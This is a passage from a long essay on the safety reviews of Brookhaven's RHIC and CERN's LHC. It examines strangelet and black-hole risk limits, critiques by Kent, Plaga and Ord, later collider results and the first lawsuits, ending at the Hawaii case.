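4. Such a strangelet survives the knocks that bring it to rest in surrounding material.
5. It then fuses with nuclei and grows, in a runaway reaction that consumes the Earth.

There were theoretical reasons to doubt the first three. Ordinary matter consists of up and down quarks, and Edward Witten had suggested in a 1984 paper that adding strange quarks might make it more stable. From rough calculations, the committee judged this "unlikely, but not impossible" for large lumps and less likely for small ones, because surface effects make them less stable.

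A strangelet's charge matters because nuclei are positive. A positive strangelet would repel them, collect a cloud of electrons and sit harmlessly in the material it reached. Strange quarks are heavier than up and down quarks, so strange matter should contain slightly fewer of them, which leaves it positive. Stronger forces between the quarks could make it negative, but the same forces would tend to break it apart.

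Making a strangelet would also be hard. Strangelets are cold and RHIC's collisions are extremely hot, so physicists compared this to producing an ice cube in a furnace. A negative strangelet as heavy as 20 protons would need 22 strange quarks in one place. Using measurements of how often particles clump together in such collisions, the committee estimated that one would form in every 10<sup>46</sup> collisions, if it could exist at all, and the plan for RHIC was 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions. The committee also expected strangelets to form less often at higher energies, and physicists had found none in searches at lower-energy accelerators at Brookhaven and CERN.

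Theory gave little reason to rule out the last two conditions. A negative strangelet would attract a nucleus, absorb it, become positive, capture electrons until it was negative again, and repeat the process. The growth might stop if the strangelet reached a stable positive form or if the energy released broke it up, but the committee couldn't show that either would happen. If it didn't stop, the result would be a ball about 100 metres in radius with the mass of the Earth.

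### The Moon limit

The committee thought these theoretical arguments were enough, but it also looked for evidence that relied less on them. It chose the Moon because the Moon has no atmosphere, so cosmic rays hit its iron-bearing soil directly.

About 10<sup>28</sup> sufficiently energetic collisions between iron nuclei have happened on the Moon in five billion years. They differ from RHIC's because a fast nucleus hits a stationary one, so whatever they produce flies onward at high speed, and a strangelet would probably break up before it stopped. The committee allowed for this by assuming that only one in a million survived, which leaves the equivalent of 10<sup>22</sup> trials. The Moon would probably be gone if the chance of making a dangerous strangelet were much more than one in 10<sup>22</sup> per collision, so RHIC's 2 × 10<sup>11</sup> collisions could carry a total risk of at most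 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup>.

That calculation assumes that iron collisions are about as likely as gold collisions to produce strangelets, and that the energies of Brookhaven's older accelerator are high enough to produce them. Dropping either assumption leaves fewer natural collisions to count and weakens the limit. The committee published two versions of its figures, in 1999 and 2000.

| Natural collisions counted | Limit on the risk over ten years, first version | Second version |
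|---|---|---|
| Iron on iron, at the older accelerator's energies | 2 × 10<sup>-10</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>-11</sup> |
| Gold on iron, at the older accelerator's energies | 2 × 10<sup>-5</sup> | 2 × 10<sup>-6</sup> |
| Iron on iron, at RHIC's energies | 10<sup>-4</sup> | 10<sup>-5</sup> |

If only gold collisions at RHIC's energies count, the second version gives a limit of 1, which rules nothing out. The committee preferred the strongest figure because theory suggested that lower energies were better for making strangelets. The most reassuring evidence from the Moon therefore depended on the theory it was meant to support.

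### The supernova limit

Three CERN theorists, Dar, De Rújula and Heinz (1999), found a more serious gap. In *Will relativistic heavy-ion colliders destroy our planet?*, they pointed out that two nuclei meeting head-on at equal speeds might leave a strangelet almost at rest. If strangelets formed only nearly at rest relative to a collision's centre of mass, any made on the Moon would be moving at nearly the speed of light and would break apart on impact. The Moon's survival would then not be evidence that RHIC was safe.

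They therefore looked for head-on collisions in nature and found them in space, where cosmic rays occasionally hit each other. A slow strangelet made there would drift in the gas between the stars until the gas collapsed into a new star, which the strangelet would consume. The star's destruction would look something like a supernova, and astronomers know roughly how often those occur.

Let p be the chance that one RHIC-like collision makes a slow, dangerous strangelet. Dar and his co-authors calculated that a star like the Sun would then have a probability of about 10<sup>16</sup> × p of containing one. A typical galaxy has about 2.5 × 10<sup>10</sup> stars and has existed for about 10<sup>10</sup> years, so strangelets would destroy roughly 2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> × p stars a year. Astronomers see at most about five supernovae per galaxy every thousand years, and the three theorists assumed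 that no more than half as many again could be of an unknown kind. That requires

2.5 × 10<sup>16</sup> × p < 2.5 × 10<sup>-3</sup>, or p < 10<sup>-19</sup>

RHIC would make 2 × 10<sup>10</sup> collisions a year, which put the upper limit on the risk at 2 × 10<sup>-9</sup> a year, or 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> over ten years. If strangelets consumed stars too slowly to look like supernovae, the most pessimistic limit was a hundred times weaker.

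This method avoids the problem with the Moon but assumes that strangelets last for the millions of years a star takes to form. Jaffe and colleagues noted in their second version that a strangelet might live longer than a ten-millionth of a second, long enough to stop in matter and start growing at RHIC, but still decay long before it reached a star. The supernova limit would then "evaporate". They thanked both Kent and Wagner for correspondence on this point. Wagner was the magazine reader whose letter had helped start the affair.

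So each group found a flaw in the other's limit. A short lifetime wouldn't protect the Moon, because a strangelet made there would already be inside it. For both limits to fail, strangelets would have to form only at rest, only from very heavy nuclei or only at high energies, and have lifetimes in the right range. The committee reasonably considered this contrived, but conceded that there was "no totally satisfactory, totally empirical limit" on the risk.

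### "A comfortable margin of error"

In the first version of their report, the four physicists wrote that the two weaker Moon limits still left "a comfortable margin of error". One of those limits was a 1 in 10,000 chance of destroying the Earth. Kent commented that no sane person would try to reassure the public with such a figure, and he suspected that the committee had confused itself.

In a note added in 2015 he guessed how. If RHIC were almost certain to cause a disaster, the same physics would have produced about 10,000 dangerous strangelets on the Moon, and the Moon's chance of surviving would be e<sup>-10,000</sup>, or practically zero. This makes the Moon's survival look like overwhelming evidence of safety, but it is only weak evidence against the small chance of disaster that people wanted to exclude. If the risk at RHIC were 1 in 10,000, the expected number of strangelets on the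 Moon would be one, and the Moon would have a 37% chance of surviving.

The committee made a similar mistake when it described the supernova limit as 10<sup>8</sup> times below what safety required. Multiplying 2 × 10<sup>-8</sup> by 10<sup>8</sup> gives 2, so this safety standard would have allowed the certain destruction of the Earth. Dar and his co-authors wrote that it was "safe to run RHIC for 500 million years", apparently because their annual limit was one in 500 million. Johnson compares this to saying that a house on land that floods once a century is safe for 100 years.

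After Kent complained, the committee removed the reassuring phrases. In the second version, of May 2000, the limits were ten times lower and the committee said it would not try to decide what level of risk was acceptable. Kent thought this was an adequate scientific response but a poor public one. He understood that the government had authorised RHIC partly on the basis of the first version. As far as he knew, Brookhaven never asked for authorisation again, and in April 2003 its website still directed readers to the uncorrected text.

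Kent also made an error, giving the committee's weakest original limit in his published article as 1 in 5,000, twice the correct figure. Johnson repeated it in *The Black Hole Case* (2009) and discovered the error years later when he tried to derive the number himself. None of these errors changed the physics, but they show how easily experts can misread a very small probability even when the calculation behind it is sound.

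### How small a limit is small enough?

Kent's main argument concerned the limits themselves. His example of 120 expected deaths came from the supernova limit, and the committee's weakest revised limit allows 60,000. He then compared these with the rules for an ordinary hazard. Britain's radiation authority wanted operators of nuclear waste sites to keep certain risks below one in a million a year, for accidents that would typically kill about five people. The world's population was roughly a billion times larger than that, so a consistent rule would require the annual risk of killing everyone to be well below

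10<sup>-6</sup> ÷ 10<sup>9</sup> = 10<sup>-15</sup>

The supernova limit misses this by a factor of two million, and even the strongest Moon limit misses it by a factor of 2,000.

Destroying the Earth would also prevent future people from living. If the planet could support ten billion people at a time for another billion years, and each lived for a century, about 10<sup>17</sup> future lives would be lost. Counting them lowers the acceptable risk to 10<sup>-22</sup> a year. Kent presented this as a crude calculation and accepted that many people would reject it, but he pointed out that the same British rules gave future generations at least as much protection as the living.

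Alvaro De Rújula, who led the CERN group, told *New Scientist* that it was "absurd" to multiply the limit by the world's population. This is weak as a general objection, because risk analysts routinely multiply a probability by the number of deaths. A better objection is that the 120 deaths are an upper bound rather than a forecast, but Kent had stressed that himself.

Others told Kent that he had ignored the benefits of the research, or that his standard would stop progress. He answered that benefits might justify a risk but couldn't make it negligible, and that more theoretical work and a cautious series of preliminary experiments could have tightened the limits. Some people at CERN and Brookhaven discussed an "asteroid test", under which an artificial risk is acceptable if it is smaller than the natural risk of extinction by an asteroid, about 10<sup>-9</sup> a year. Kent replied that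 an industry that killed 10,000 people a year could hardly defend itself by noting that many more die of natural causes.

The committee argued in its defence that the limits were never central. Jaffe and colleagues held that theory alone excluded a disaster, and that several separate theoretical arguments would all have to be wrong before RHIC could be dangerous. Kent said this position was possibly defensible but was not the one Brookhaven had publicised. The first version had claimed both that theory "firmly excluded" a disaster and that the evidence could "decisively rule out" a dangerous strangelet.

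Kent seems clearly right about the limits. The theoretical case for safety was much stronger than the limits were, and the true risk was probably far below any of them, but nobody gave and defended an estimate of the chance that the theory was wrong. Francesco Calogero, an Italian physicist who also thought the risk was tiny, complained that the reviewers seemed more concerned with public relations than with complete objectivity. He proposed that the laboratory appoint a second team to try to prove the experiment dangerous.

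### Survivors always observe survival

The limit on vacuum decay was the only one in the Brookhaven review low enough to meet Kent's thresholds, but it relied on Hut and Rees's argument that the vacuum can't have decayed anywhere that could have affected us, because we are still here. Tegmark and Bostrom (2005), in *How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?*, objected that people will always find that their own planet has survived, however common such disasters are. Even if vacuum decay sterilised a typical region of space every 10,000 years, any observers would be in regions that had so far escaped.

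Evidence from other planets and stars mostly avoids this problem. If Mars had turned into strange matter a billion years ago, people on Earth could still be alive to notice. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed out that the other planets still exist, as do many very old stars. Vacuum decay is harder to assess, because it would spread at the speed of light and kill any observer at the moment it became visible. To estimate its frequency, they used the Earth's age. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that formed early, before a disaster reached their part of the universe. The Earth formed 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which is fairly late. They concluded with 99.9% confidence that natural disasters of this kind strike a given place less than about once in a billion years. The Brookhaven report implied that such collisions happen in nature at least a thousand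 times more often than in accelerators, so they put the annual risk from accelerators below 10<sup>-12</sup>.

Kent's *Planetary catastrophe risks cannot generally be inferred from the Earth's formation date* disputes this. If disasters destroy planets at a constant rate, a planet that formed late is as likely to survive its first few billion years as one that formed early, so the Earth's formation date is no evidence about that rate. The inference works only for disasters that would also have stopped the planet from forming. Kent is right about strangelets and black holes, but vacuum decay would presumably stop planets from forming, and Tegmark and Bostrom needed the argument most for vacuum decay.

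His second objection weakens the final figure more. On the committee's most pessimistic assumptions, natural collisions outnumber RHIC's by only ten to one, which would raise the limit to 10<sup>-10</sup> a year. He also disputed Tegmark and Bostrom's description of 10<sup>-12</sup> as "reassuringly small". That limit allows less than one expected death a year but is still a thousand times his radiation-based standard.

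### After the review

The committee had assumed that RHIC, which started up in 2000, would collide gold nuclei for ten years. Johnson reports that by 2016 the machine was in its fifteenth year, had also collided copper and uranium nuclei, and could produce many times more collisions than its original design allowed, all without a new safety assessment. The upper bound on the total risk rises in proportion to the number of collisions. Federal law let the laboratory and its parent department decide for themselves whether to reassess the risk.

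When asked about the upgrades in 2014, Brookhaven physicists replied that the programme was safe because the collisions so far had caused no trouble. Johnson objected that a strangelet might grow inside the Earth for many years unnoticed. Tegmark and Bostrom's point also applies to the physicists' argument, since nobody could have survived a catastrophe to report it.

RHIC has shut down. *The many lives of RHIC* (Dunlop and Fischer, 2026) looks back on 25 years of discoveries at the collider. Brookhaven National Laboratory's *Engineering the Teamwork Behind Big Science* (2026) describes the removal of STAR, one of RHIC's detectors.

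The collider's measurements are better evidence than its uneventful history, because they tested the theory of how such collisions behave. They mattered most for the LHC, which would also collide heavy nuclei, at about 30 times the energy. Dar and colleagues had calculated that their supernova argument would be some 50,000 times weaker for the LHC, and advised finding a better argument. In 2008 Ellis and colleagues concluded that RHIC's data had confirmed and strengthened the case against strangelet production at the LHC.

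## Black holes at the Large Hadron Collider, 2003 to the present

In 1999 the four physicists who reviewed Brookhaven's collider wrote that a machine able to make a dangerous black hole was "a pipe dream" for the foreseeable future. Two years later, as Johnson recounts in *The Black Hole Case*, two pairs of theorists predicted that the LHC might make black holes, perhaps one every second. Steven Giddings and Scott Thomas wrote "High energy colliders as black hole factories", and Savas Dimopoulos and Greg Landsberg wrote "Black Holes at the Large Hadron Collider". Both pairs assumed that space has more than three dimensions, while the Brookhaven reviewers had assumed only three.

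Extra dimensions could explain why gravity is so weak that a fridge magnet can hold up a paperclip against the pull of the whole Earth. In some theories, gravity is about as strong as the other forces, but it spreads into additional dimensions too small to notice, while the other forces stay in the usual three. Two particles closer together than the size of those dimensions would then attract each other much more strongly than Newton's law predicts. Halving the distance between two objects normally makes gravity four times as strong, but with two extra dimensions, it would become sixteen times as strong at distances smaller than those dimensions.

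The *Planck energy* is the energy at which gravity between colliding particles becomes strong. In three-dimensional space it is more than 10<sup>15</sup> TeV (a TeV is a trillion electronvolts), far beyond the reach of any collider, but if space has extra dimensions it might be as low as 1 TeV. CERN designed the LHC to collide protons at 14 TeV.

Neither pair of theorists presented these black holes as dangerous, because physicists expected them to evaporate. Stephen Hawking had calculated in 1974 that quantum effects make black holes give off particles and lose mass, and that the smallest are the hottest and disappear fastest. One made at the LHC should last about 10<sup>-27</sup> seconds. But nobody had observed this Hawking radiation, and Dimopoulos and Landsberg suggested using colliders to test for it. Ord and colleagues trace the safety dispute to that suggestion. Critics asked how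 CERN could count on evaporation to protect the Earth if physicists still needed to test whether black holes evaporate.

### The reviews of 2003 and 2008

In CERN's first review, *Study of potentially dangerous events during heavy-ion collisions at the LHC*, Blaizot, Iliopoulos and colleagues (2003) accepted that black holes "will be produced" if the new theories are right, but concluded that they pose no conceivable risk because they would evaporate. CERN's public page *Safety of the LHC* describes the six reviewers as independent scientists, although one of them, Peter Sonderegger, worked at CERN.

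In 2004 William Unruh, a physicist who had helped establish the theory that black holes evaporate by emitting Hawking radiation, wrote with Ralf Schützhold that whether real black holes emit it "remains an open question". Walter Wagner, whose letter had helped start the Brookhaven affair, used the paper against CERN. Unruh told the *New York Times* that the critics had missed his point, and that physics would have to be very weird for black holes not to evaporate. In 2007 he called Hawking's derivation "nonsense" but the effect itself "almost certainly right", because similar effects appear in physical systems analogous to black holes.

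That year CERN's management set up the LHC Safety Assessment Group. Its members were John Ellis, Gian Giudice, Michelangelo Mangano and Urs Wiedemann of CERN, and Igor Tkachev of the Institute for Nuclear Research in Moscow. (Johnson counts all five as CERN physicists, but notes that a revised version of their report dropped Tkachev's CERN affiliation.) Mangano also began a long technical study with Giddings, who said he took it on because his "black hole factories" paper had raised so many questions. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) supplied the group's evidence on what stable black holes would do. Mangano had therefore co-written the main evidence that he and the other four members were assessing.

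The president of CERN's Council, which represents the member governments, asked its Scientific Policy Committee for a further opinion. A panel of five physicists, including the Nobel laureate Gerard 't Hooft, read both documents. The committee's *SPC Report on LSAG Documents* fully endorsed the conclusions and described the astronomical evidence as "irrefutable". This was a real check by competent people, but all were physicists advising the laboratory that wanted to run the machine. Outsiders had little time to check the work themselves. Giddings and Mangano gave their paper to the assessment group before showing it to other physicists. It came out in June 2008, and the LHC's first beam circulated that September.

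### Why the Earth's survival was not enough

Ellis and colleagues first argued from cosmic rays. Since the Earth formed, more than 3 × 10<sup>22</sup> cosmic rays have hit it with collision energies at least as high as the LHC's. Each of the LHC's two main detectors would record about 10<sup>17</sup> collisions over its lifetime, so cosmic rays have already produced the equivalent of about 100,000 LHC programmes on the Earth and about a billion on the Sun.

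These numbers are weaker evidence of safety for black holes than they appear, for the same reason that the Moon limit on strangelets was. A black hole made in the LHC's head-on collisions could be moving slowly, while one made by a cosmic ray would continue at nearly the speed of light. A fast black hole with no electric charge would interact with matter only through gravity, and Giddings and Mangano estimated that it would hit roughly one particle while crossing the Earth. Cosmic rays could therefore have been making such black holes for billions of years without harming the Earth, because each one would have passed through it.

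Most black holes made at the LHC would escape the Earth, because the momenta in a collision rarely cancel closely enough to leave a black hole moving slower than the Earth's escape velocity of 11 kilometres per second. Giddings and Mangano assumed, as a precaution, that some would stay.

Johnson criticises Ellis and colleagues for implying that the Earth's survival settles the matter when Giddings and Mangano had conceded that it doesn't. This is a bit harsh on the Ellis report, which explains the problem of speed a few pages later. It is a fairer criticism of the safety page CERN wrote for the public, which says, "Whatever the LHC will do, Nature has already done many times over".

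### Decay, charge and dense stars

The full argument has several layers, and someone who rejects one of them still has to deal with the next.

#### Black holes should decay

Quantum mechanics gives a more general reason than Hawking's calculation to expect black holes to decay. A particle decays unless doing so would violate a conservation law. An electron is stable because no lighter particle can carry away its electric charge. But a black hole made from two quarks has no conserved property that ordinary particles lack, so it can decay into the same kinds of particle that made it. It should also do so quickly, because the rate of decay is closely related to the rate of production. This argument doesn't depend on the details of Hawking's derivation, though it assumes that quantum mechanics applies to black holes in the usual way.

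#### Stable black holes should keep their charge

If the black holes were stable, most would start out charged, because the quarks that formed them carry electric charge. A charged black hole would lose energy in matter the way other charged particles do, which physicists have measured very well. Giddings and Mangano calculated that the Earth would stop charged black holes with masses up to about 7 TeV (a unit of energy that physicists also use for mass), and that the Sun would stop those well above 100 TeV. If the LHC could make charged, stable black holes, billions of them would already have collected inside the Earth and the Sun, without any visible effect.

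A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge. It could do so through the *Schwinger mechanism*, in which the intense electric field around the black hole creates pairs of particles that carry the charge off. But this mechanism relies on nearly the same quantum principles as Hawking radiation. If physicists have misunderstood those principles so badly that black holes don't evaporate, then black holes probably can't shed their charge either, and the survival of the Earth and Sun is again good evidence of safety.

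This is a strong point in CERN's favour. Kent had warned that two arguments against strangelets shared assumptions, so one mistake could defeat both. Here, a mistake about the shared principle would probably leave the Earth safe. The danger arises only if Hawking radiation fails while the closely related Schwinger mechanism works, and Giddings and Mangano could find no consistent theory in which that happens. But they found that the Schwinger mechanism operates outside the black hole's *horizon*, the boundary from which nothing returns, while Hawking radiation involves the horizon itself. Some unknown fact about horizons might conceivably block only the radiation, so they also considered black holes that were both stable and neutral.

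#### Dense stars would already have died

A neutral black hole trapped inside the Earth would begin much smaller than a proton and at first absorb only particles that came extremely close. As it grew, its gravity would start to overcome the electric forces holding nearby nuclei in place and could pull them in. Once it could draw in particles from more than an atom's width away, the matter around it would flow in like a fluid.

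How long a black hole would take to do significant damage to the Earth depends on how far the extra-strong gravity extends. Beyond a certain distance, the *crossover radius*, gravity returns to its ordinary strength. Giddings and Mangano found that if this radius is less than about 20 nanometres, the width of roughly a hundred atoms, the black hole could do no significant damage before the end of the Sun's natural life. With a larger radius it might, so they needed other evidence that such black holes don't exist.

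White dwarfs and neutron stars are dense enough to stop even a fast, neutral black hole. A white dwarf is a burnt-out star with about the mass of the Sun and the size of the Earth, and a neutron star is far denser. If cosmic rays were making these black holes, some would have lodged in white dwarfs and destroyed them.

Only some white dwarfs can be used as evidence. Many have strong magnetic fields, which drain energy from cosmic rays before they reach the surface, and lighter ones might not stop the black holes. Johnson reports that the argument relied on eight observed stars that were heavy and old enough and had weak enough fields. Neutron stars have much stronger fields, so cosmic rays can't easily make black holes on their surfaces. But a neutral black hole made in a companion star could still reach one, as could a high-energy neutrino, which magnetic fields don't affect. Giddings and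 Mangano thought this evidence was good but did not rely on it completely, because nobody had yet detected neutrinos of the necessary energy.

They assumed that black holes would grow at the fastest plausible rate in the Earth and the slowest in the stars. They also assumed that the highest-energy cosmic rays are mostly heavy nuclei, which would produce the fewest black holes. The table gives their results, though the Earth figure for five dimensions is as Johnson reports it. The dimensions include time, so the familiar world has four.

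| Dimensions | Shortest time to consume the Earth | Time to consume a dense star |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 300,000 years | A few thousand years (white dwarf) |
| 6 | Tens of thousands of years | Similar to five dimensions (white dwarf) |
| 7 | 6 to 80 billion years | At most 80 million years (white dwarf) |
| 8 or more | About 100 billion years | About 10 million years (neutron star) |

Astronomers have observed white dwarfs more than a billion years old. Their survival rules out stable, neutral black holes if the crossover radius is more than about 1.5 nanometres. The Earth is in danger only if that radius is more than 20 nanometres, so the white dwarfs rule out every dangerous case. Giddings and Mangano concluded that there was "no risk of any significance whatsoever".

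Johnson sees a pattern of "retreat and refortification", in which physicists present an argument as beyond doubt, quietly drop it when someone exposes a weakness, and present the next one with the same conviction. He goes too far in saying that the 2008 reviewers abandoned evaporation, since they still put it first. Reviewers should also add evidence in response to a doubt, and Ord and his co-authors praised the layers of argument for this reason. But Johnson is right about the conviction. The 2003 reviewers found no basis for any conceivable threat, even though their case against black holes rested on evaporation, which nobody had observed. The 2008 reviewers had much better evidence but repeated the same words, so a reader could not have told from the conclusion how much the case had improved.

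### Rössler and Plaga

Otto Rössler, a chaos theorist at the University of Tübingen, wrote in 2008 that by his calculations a black hole might destroy the Earth a little more than five years after the LHC reached full energy. Two journals rejected his work. CERN didn't answer him formally, but it arranged for Hermann Nicolai, of the Max Planck Institute for Gravitational Physics, to comment. Nicolai found the argument invalid and internally inconsistent. CERN posted his comments on a website about its environmental record, separate from its science and safety pages.

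Rainer Plaga, a physicist in Bonn, raised a more technical challenge in *On the potential catastrophic risk from metastable quantum-black holes* (2008). He accepted Giddings and Mangano's calculations but said they had considered only black holes that evaporate at once and black holes that never radiate. He used a model by Roberto Casadio and Benjamin Harms in which a very small black hole radiates weakly at first and more strongly as it gains mass. In his example, a black hole trapped in the Earth grows to about a kilogram within milliseconds. By then its radiation pushes matter away hard enough to limit further growth, and it goes on to convert matter into energy at a steady rate of about 17,000 tonnes a year.

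The power output would be about 5 × 10<sup>16</sup> watts, 1,300 times the heat that flows out of the Earth's interior. Near the surface this would resemble a large hydrogen bomb going off every second. But a similar black hole inside a white dwarf would add less than a millionth of the Sun's brightness, too little for astronomers to notice, and would take far longer than the age of the universe to consume the star. If Plaga was right, the existence of old white dwarfs was therefore not evidence that such black holes were safe.

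Giddings and Mangano replied within weeks, in *Comments on claimed risk from metastable black holes* (2008), that Plaga had overestimated the radiated power by a factor of 10<sup>23</sup>. In the standard theory, a black hole's radiation depends on its size, and one as large as Plaga's should emit about a tenth of a microwatt. They said he had applied a formula that gives the radiation in terms of mass where the ordinary relation between mass and size no longer holds. As a result, a scenario meant to weaken Hawking radiation had enormously strengthened it. They added that their white dwarf limits would apply to his black holes anyway.

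In a later revision, Plaga answered that he had not misapplied his critics' formula, because he was deliberately using a different one from Casadio and Harms. This answers the charge that he made a mistake, but it is a weaker answer to the physical objection, because it gives no reason beyond the model itself why an object of that size should shine so brightly. Casadio, Harms and a colleague published their own analysis in 2009 and argued against catastrophic growth. The dispute was by then about the value of a critical mass in a speculative model, which had not been measured. Plaga replied that the 2009 analysis assumed a value below 10,000 kilograms, and that experiments allowed values above the roughly 13,000 kilograms at which growth would become catastrophic.

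Plaga also raised an objection that Giddings and Mangano's reply did not address. Their calculations cover only black holes with a mass-energy at least three times the Planck energy, because there is no reliable theory of lighter ones. Lighter black holes might interact less with matter and pass through white dwarfs. This is a gap in the calculations, but it matters only if the black holes are also stable and electrically neutral.

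He also proposed that CERN raise the collision energy in steps of about a factor of two and check for anything alarming before each increase. He suggested that it avoid running the machine while analysing only a tiny fraction of the collisions, and that it set the detectors to recognise a long-lived black hole at once, so that operators could stop and investigate. These precautions are sensible whether or not his physics is right, although stopping the machine would do nothing about a black hole that had already lodged in the Earth.

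### Ord's calculation for the LHC

Ord and his co-authors did not propose a new mechanism. They asked how good the safety argument would have to be. Destroying the Earth would kill at least the 6.5 billion people then alive, so if society were willing to accept *l* expected deaths, the probability of disaster P(X) would have to satisfy

6.5 × 10<sup>9</sup> × P(X) ≤ *l*

P(X) can't be smaller than the part of it that comes from argument failure, which gives

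P(X|not A) P(not A) ≤ 1.5 × 10<sup>-10</sup> × *l*

If 1,000 expected deaths were tolerable, the product on the left would have to be below 1.5 × 10<sup>-7</sup>. If the chance of a serious flaw, P(not A), were 1 in 10,000, the chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 1.5 × 10<sup>-3</sup>, or 0.15%.

Ord and colleagues chose these numbers for illustration. They thought 1 in 10,000 was generous because Brookhaven's collider had run for five years before anyone noticed that its reviewers had neglected the effect of observers' own survival. They thought it "overly bold" to assume a figure below 0.15% without a substantive argument. They wanted an interdisciplinary group to estimate the missing quantities, and said the safety assessment should not end with the 2008 report.

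CERN's reviewers had listed unlikely conditions that would all have to hold for the LHC's black holes to be dangerous, but had given no such figure. Giddings and Mangano wrote that most physicists considered it "somewhat unlikely" that gravity becomes strong at the LHC's energies, and "exceedingly improbable, if not impossible" that black holes fail to decay. The black holes would also have to lose their charge, the crossover radius would have to be large, and the evidence from white dwarfs would have to be wrong. Mangano argued that the LHC was not a global catastrophic risk at a conference on such risks at Ord's institute.

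This list supplies much of the substantive argument that Ord and his co-authors wanted. The chance of a serious mistake in the white dwarf calculation may well be higher than 1 in 10,000. Even given such a mistake, disaster would still require extra dimensions of the right kind, stable black holes and a way for them to become neutral, so its chance is probably much less than 0.15%. If the argument instead counts as flawed only when every layer fails, P(not A) should be far smaller than 1 in 10,000. The example therefore seems too pessimistic for an argument with this structure. Still, the physicists could have given a rough probability for each item on their list, and neither of the 2008 papers did.

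### What the LHC has shown since

The LHC reached 13 TeV, close to its design energy, in 2015. More than ten years of operation since then is evidence against Rössler's prediction, and against the version of Plaga's scenario in which a black hole explodes near the collider within a second. It provides no evidence about the cases that worried Giddings and Mangano, in which the Earth would show no sign of harm for tens of thousands of years.

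The LHC's experimental results have added more to the safety case than the absence of accidents has. If extra dimensions exist, some collisions should produce gravitons, the particles thought to carry gravity, which would escape into those dimensions and leave energy unaccounted for. *Possibility of hypothetical stable micro black hole production* (Sokolov and Pshirkov, 2016) reported that searches had found no sign of this. Those searches raised the lower limit on the Planck energy from about 1 TeV in 2008 to 3.5 TeV. A higher Planck energy makes black holes harder to produce, whether or not they evaporate.

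If the Planck energy is 3.5 TeV, black holes may be out of the LHC's reach. Sokolov and Pshirkov assume that a black hole must have at least five times the Planck energy, which would now be 17.5 TeV, more than the LHC's collision energy of 14 TeV. With the threshold that Plaga criticised, three times the Planck energy, the minimum is 10.5 TeV and the LHC could still make some.

Physicists have also looked for black holes directly. An evaporating black hole would produce a burst of many particles, which would be easy to detect. *A search for microscopic black holes, string balls, and sphalerons* (2026) covers collisions at 13 TeV. (String balls are objects that string theory predicts might form in place of the lightest black holes, and sphalerons are an unrelated prediction of standard particle physics.) Searches for such bursts can find only black holes that evaporate, which are harmless,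 because a stable one would not produce a burst. Without a black hole to observe, physicists can't use the LHC to carry out the test that Dimopoulos and Landsberg proposed, so Hawking radiation has no more support from colliders than it had in 2008.

### Upgrades and larger colliders

A planned upgrade, the High-Luminosity LHC, aims to increase the collision rate about sevenfold without a large increase in energy. The extra collisions matter less here than they did at Brookhaven, where they raised the upper bound on the strangelet risk. The white dwarf argument is meant to show that dangerous black holes don't exist at these energies. If so, more collisions don't increase the risk of making one.

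The CERN Scientific Policy Committee was confident that no future accelerator could trigger vacuum decay, because cosmic rays collide with one another at far greater energies than any machine will reach. But it warned that the white dwarf argument about black holes "would need further work" before anyone applied it to much more powerful colliders. CERN has since studied a Future Circular Collider that could reach 100 TeV.

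Sokolov and Pshirkov studied whether a 100 TeV collider could make stable black holes, after another physicist raised the question at a conference. They worked at Moscow institutes, including Tkachev's, and thanked him for his comments. They found that the survival of white dwarfs rules out charged, stable black holes at 100 TeV, and also neutral ones if the Planck energy is below 7.3 TeV. If the Planck energy is above about 14 TeV, the collider couldn't make any. Between those values, white dwarfs don't rule out neutral black holes, because the ones cosmic rays would make are energetic enough to pass through a white dwarf.

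They also found that Giddings and Mangano had simplified one step by giving every black hole the lowest possible mass. At 100 TeV, this would undercount the black holes that the Earth would trap by 30% to 50%. The mistake doesn't affect the safety case for the LHC, because that case doesn't depend on the number trapped.

The gap at 100 TeV is far from a prediction of disaster, because it requires stable, neutral black holes and, in practice, a six-dimensional universe. Even then, the Earth would last at least about 100,000 years after trapping a black hole. Sokolov and Pshirkov thought astronomers could close the gap either by detecting neutrinos at least ten times more energetic than any seen by 2016, or by finding old neutron stars in the dense gas clouds near the centre of the galaxy, where cosmic rays would have been making black holes around them.

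## Court cases against the colliders

Between 2008 and 2010, opponents of the LHC asked courts in Hawaii, Zurich, Strasbourg and Germany to stop the machine or limit its energy. No court issued an order against it or decided whether it was dangerous. The judges, unlike CERN's reviewers, had no stake in particle physics, but they also had no training in it, and they mostly found reasons not to assess the danger themselves.

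CERN is hard to sue because its treaties with Switzerland and France give it immunity from their courts. The Zurich suit failed for this reason, according to *The Black Hole Case*. The treaties require CERN to offer private parties some way to settle disputes, such as arbitration, but CERN chooses the form, and apparently no opponent had tried it by 2009. Some opponents took governments to court instead.

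### Hawaii, 2008 to 2010

Walter Wagner sued over Brookhaven's collider in 1999. On 21 March 2008 he and Luis Sancho, who called himself a leading researcher in "Time Theory", filed a similar suit over the LHC in federal court in Hawaii, without a lawyer. They alleged that the LHC might turn the Earth into a strangelet, drop it into a black hole, or start a runaway reaction by making a magnetic monopole, a hypothetical particle with only one magnetic pole. The defendants were the US Department of Energy, the National Science Foundation, the Fermilab physics laboratory and CERN. According to the legal blog Conflict of Laws, one of the plaintiffs told the *New York Times* that he had concentrated on the American parties and didn't know whether CERN would show up.

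The plaintiffs relied on the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study the effects of any "major Federal action" that would significantly affect the environment. Even a victory would only have paused the project while officials wrote the study.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Hawaii dismissed *Sancho v. U.S. Department of Energy et al* on 26 September 2008, about two weeks after the LHC's first beam. The United States had contributed $531 million, less than 10% of the stated construction cost, and had a non-voting observer's seat on CERN's Council. Judge Helen Gillmor concluded that this involvement was not a major federal action, so she had no jurisdiction. The plaintiffs had to prove jurisdiction, but they had disputed the government's account of its control over the project without offering any substantial written evidence. She also rejected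 the European policy documents they had cited on the precautionary principle, because these were not part of American law.

Gillmor did not rule on the physics. She accepted that scientists disagreed and that the debate was "of concern to more than just the physicists", but said that it belonged in politics. This was little help to the plaintiffs, because American politicians had no vote at CERN.

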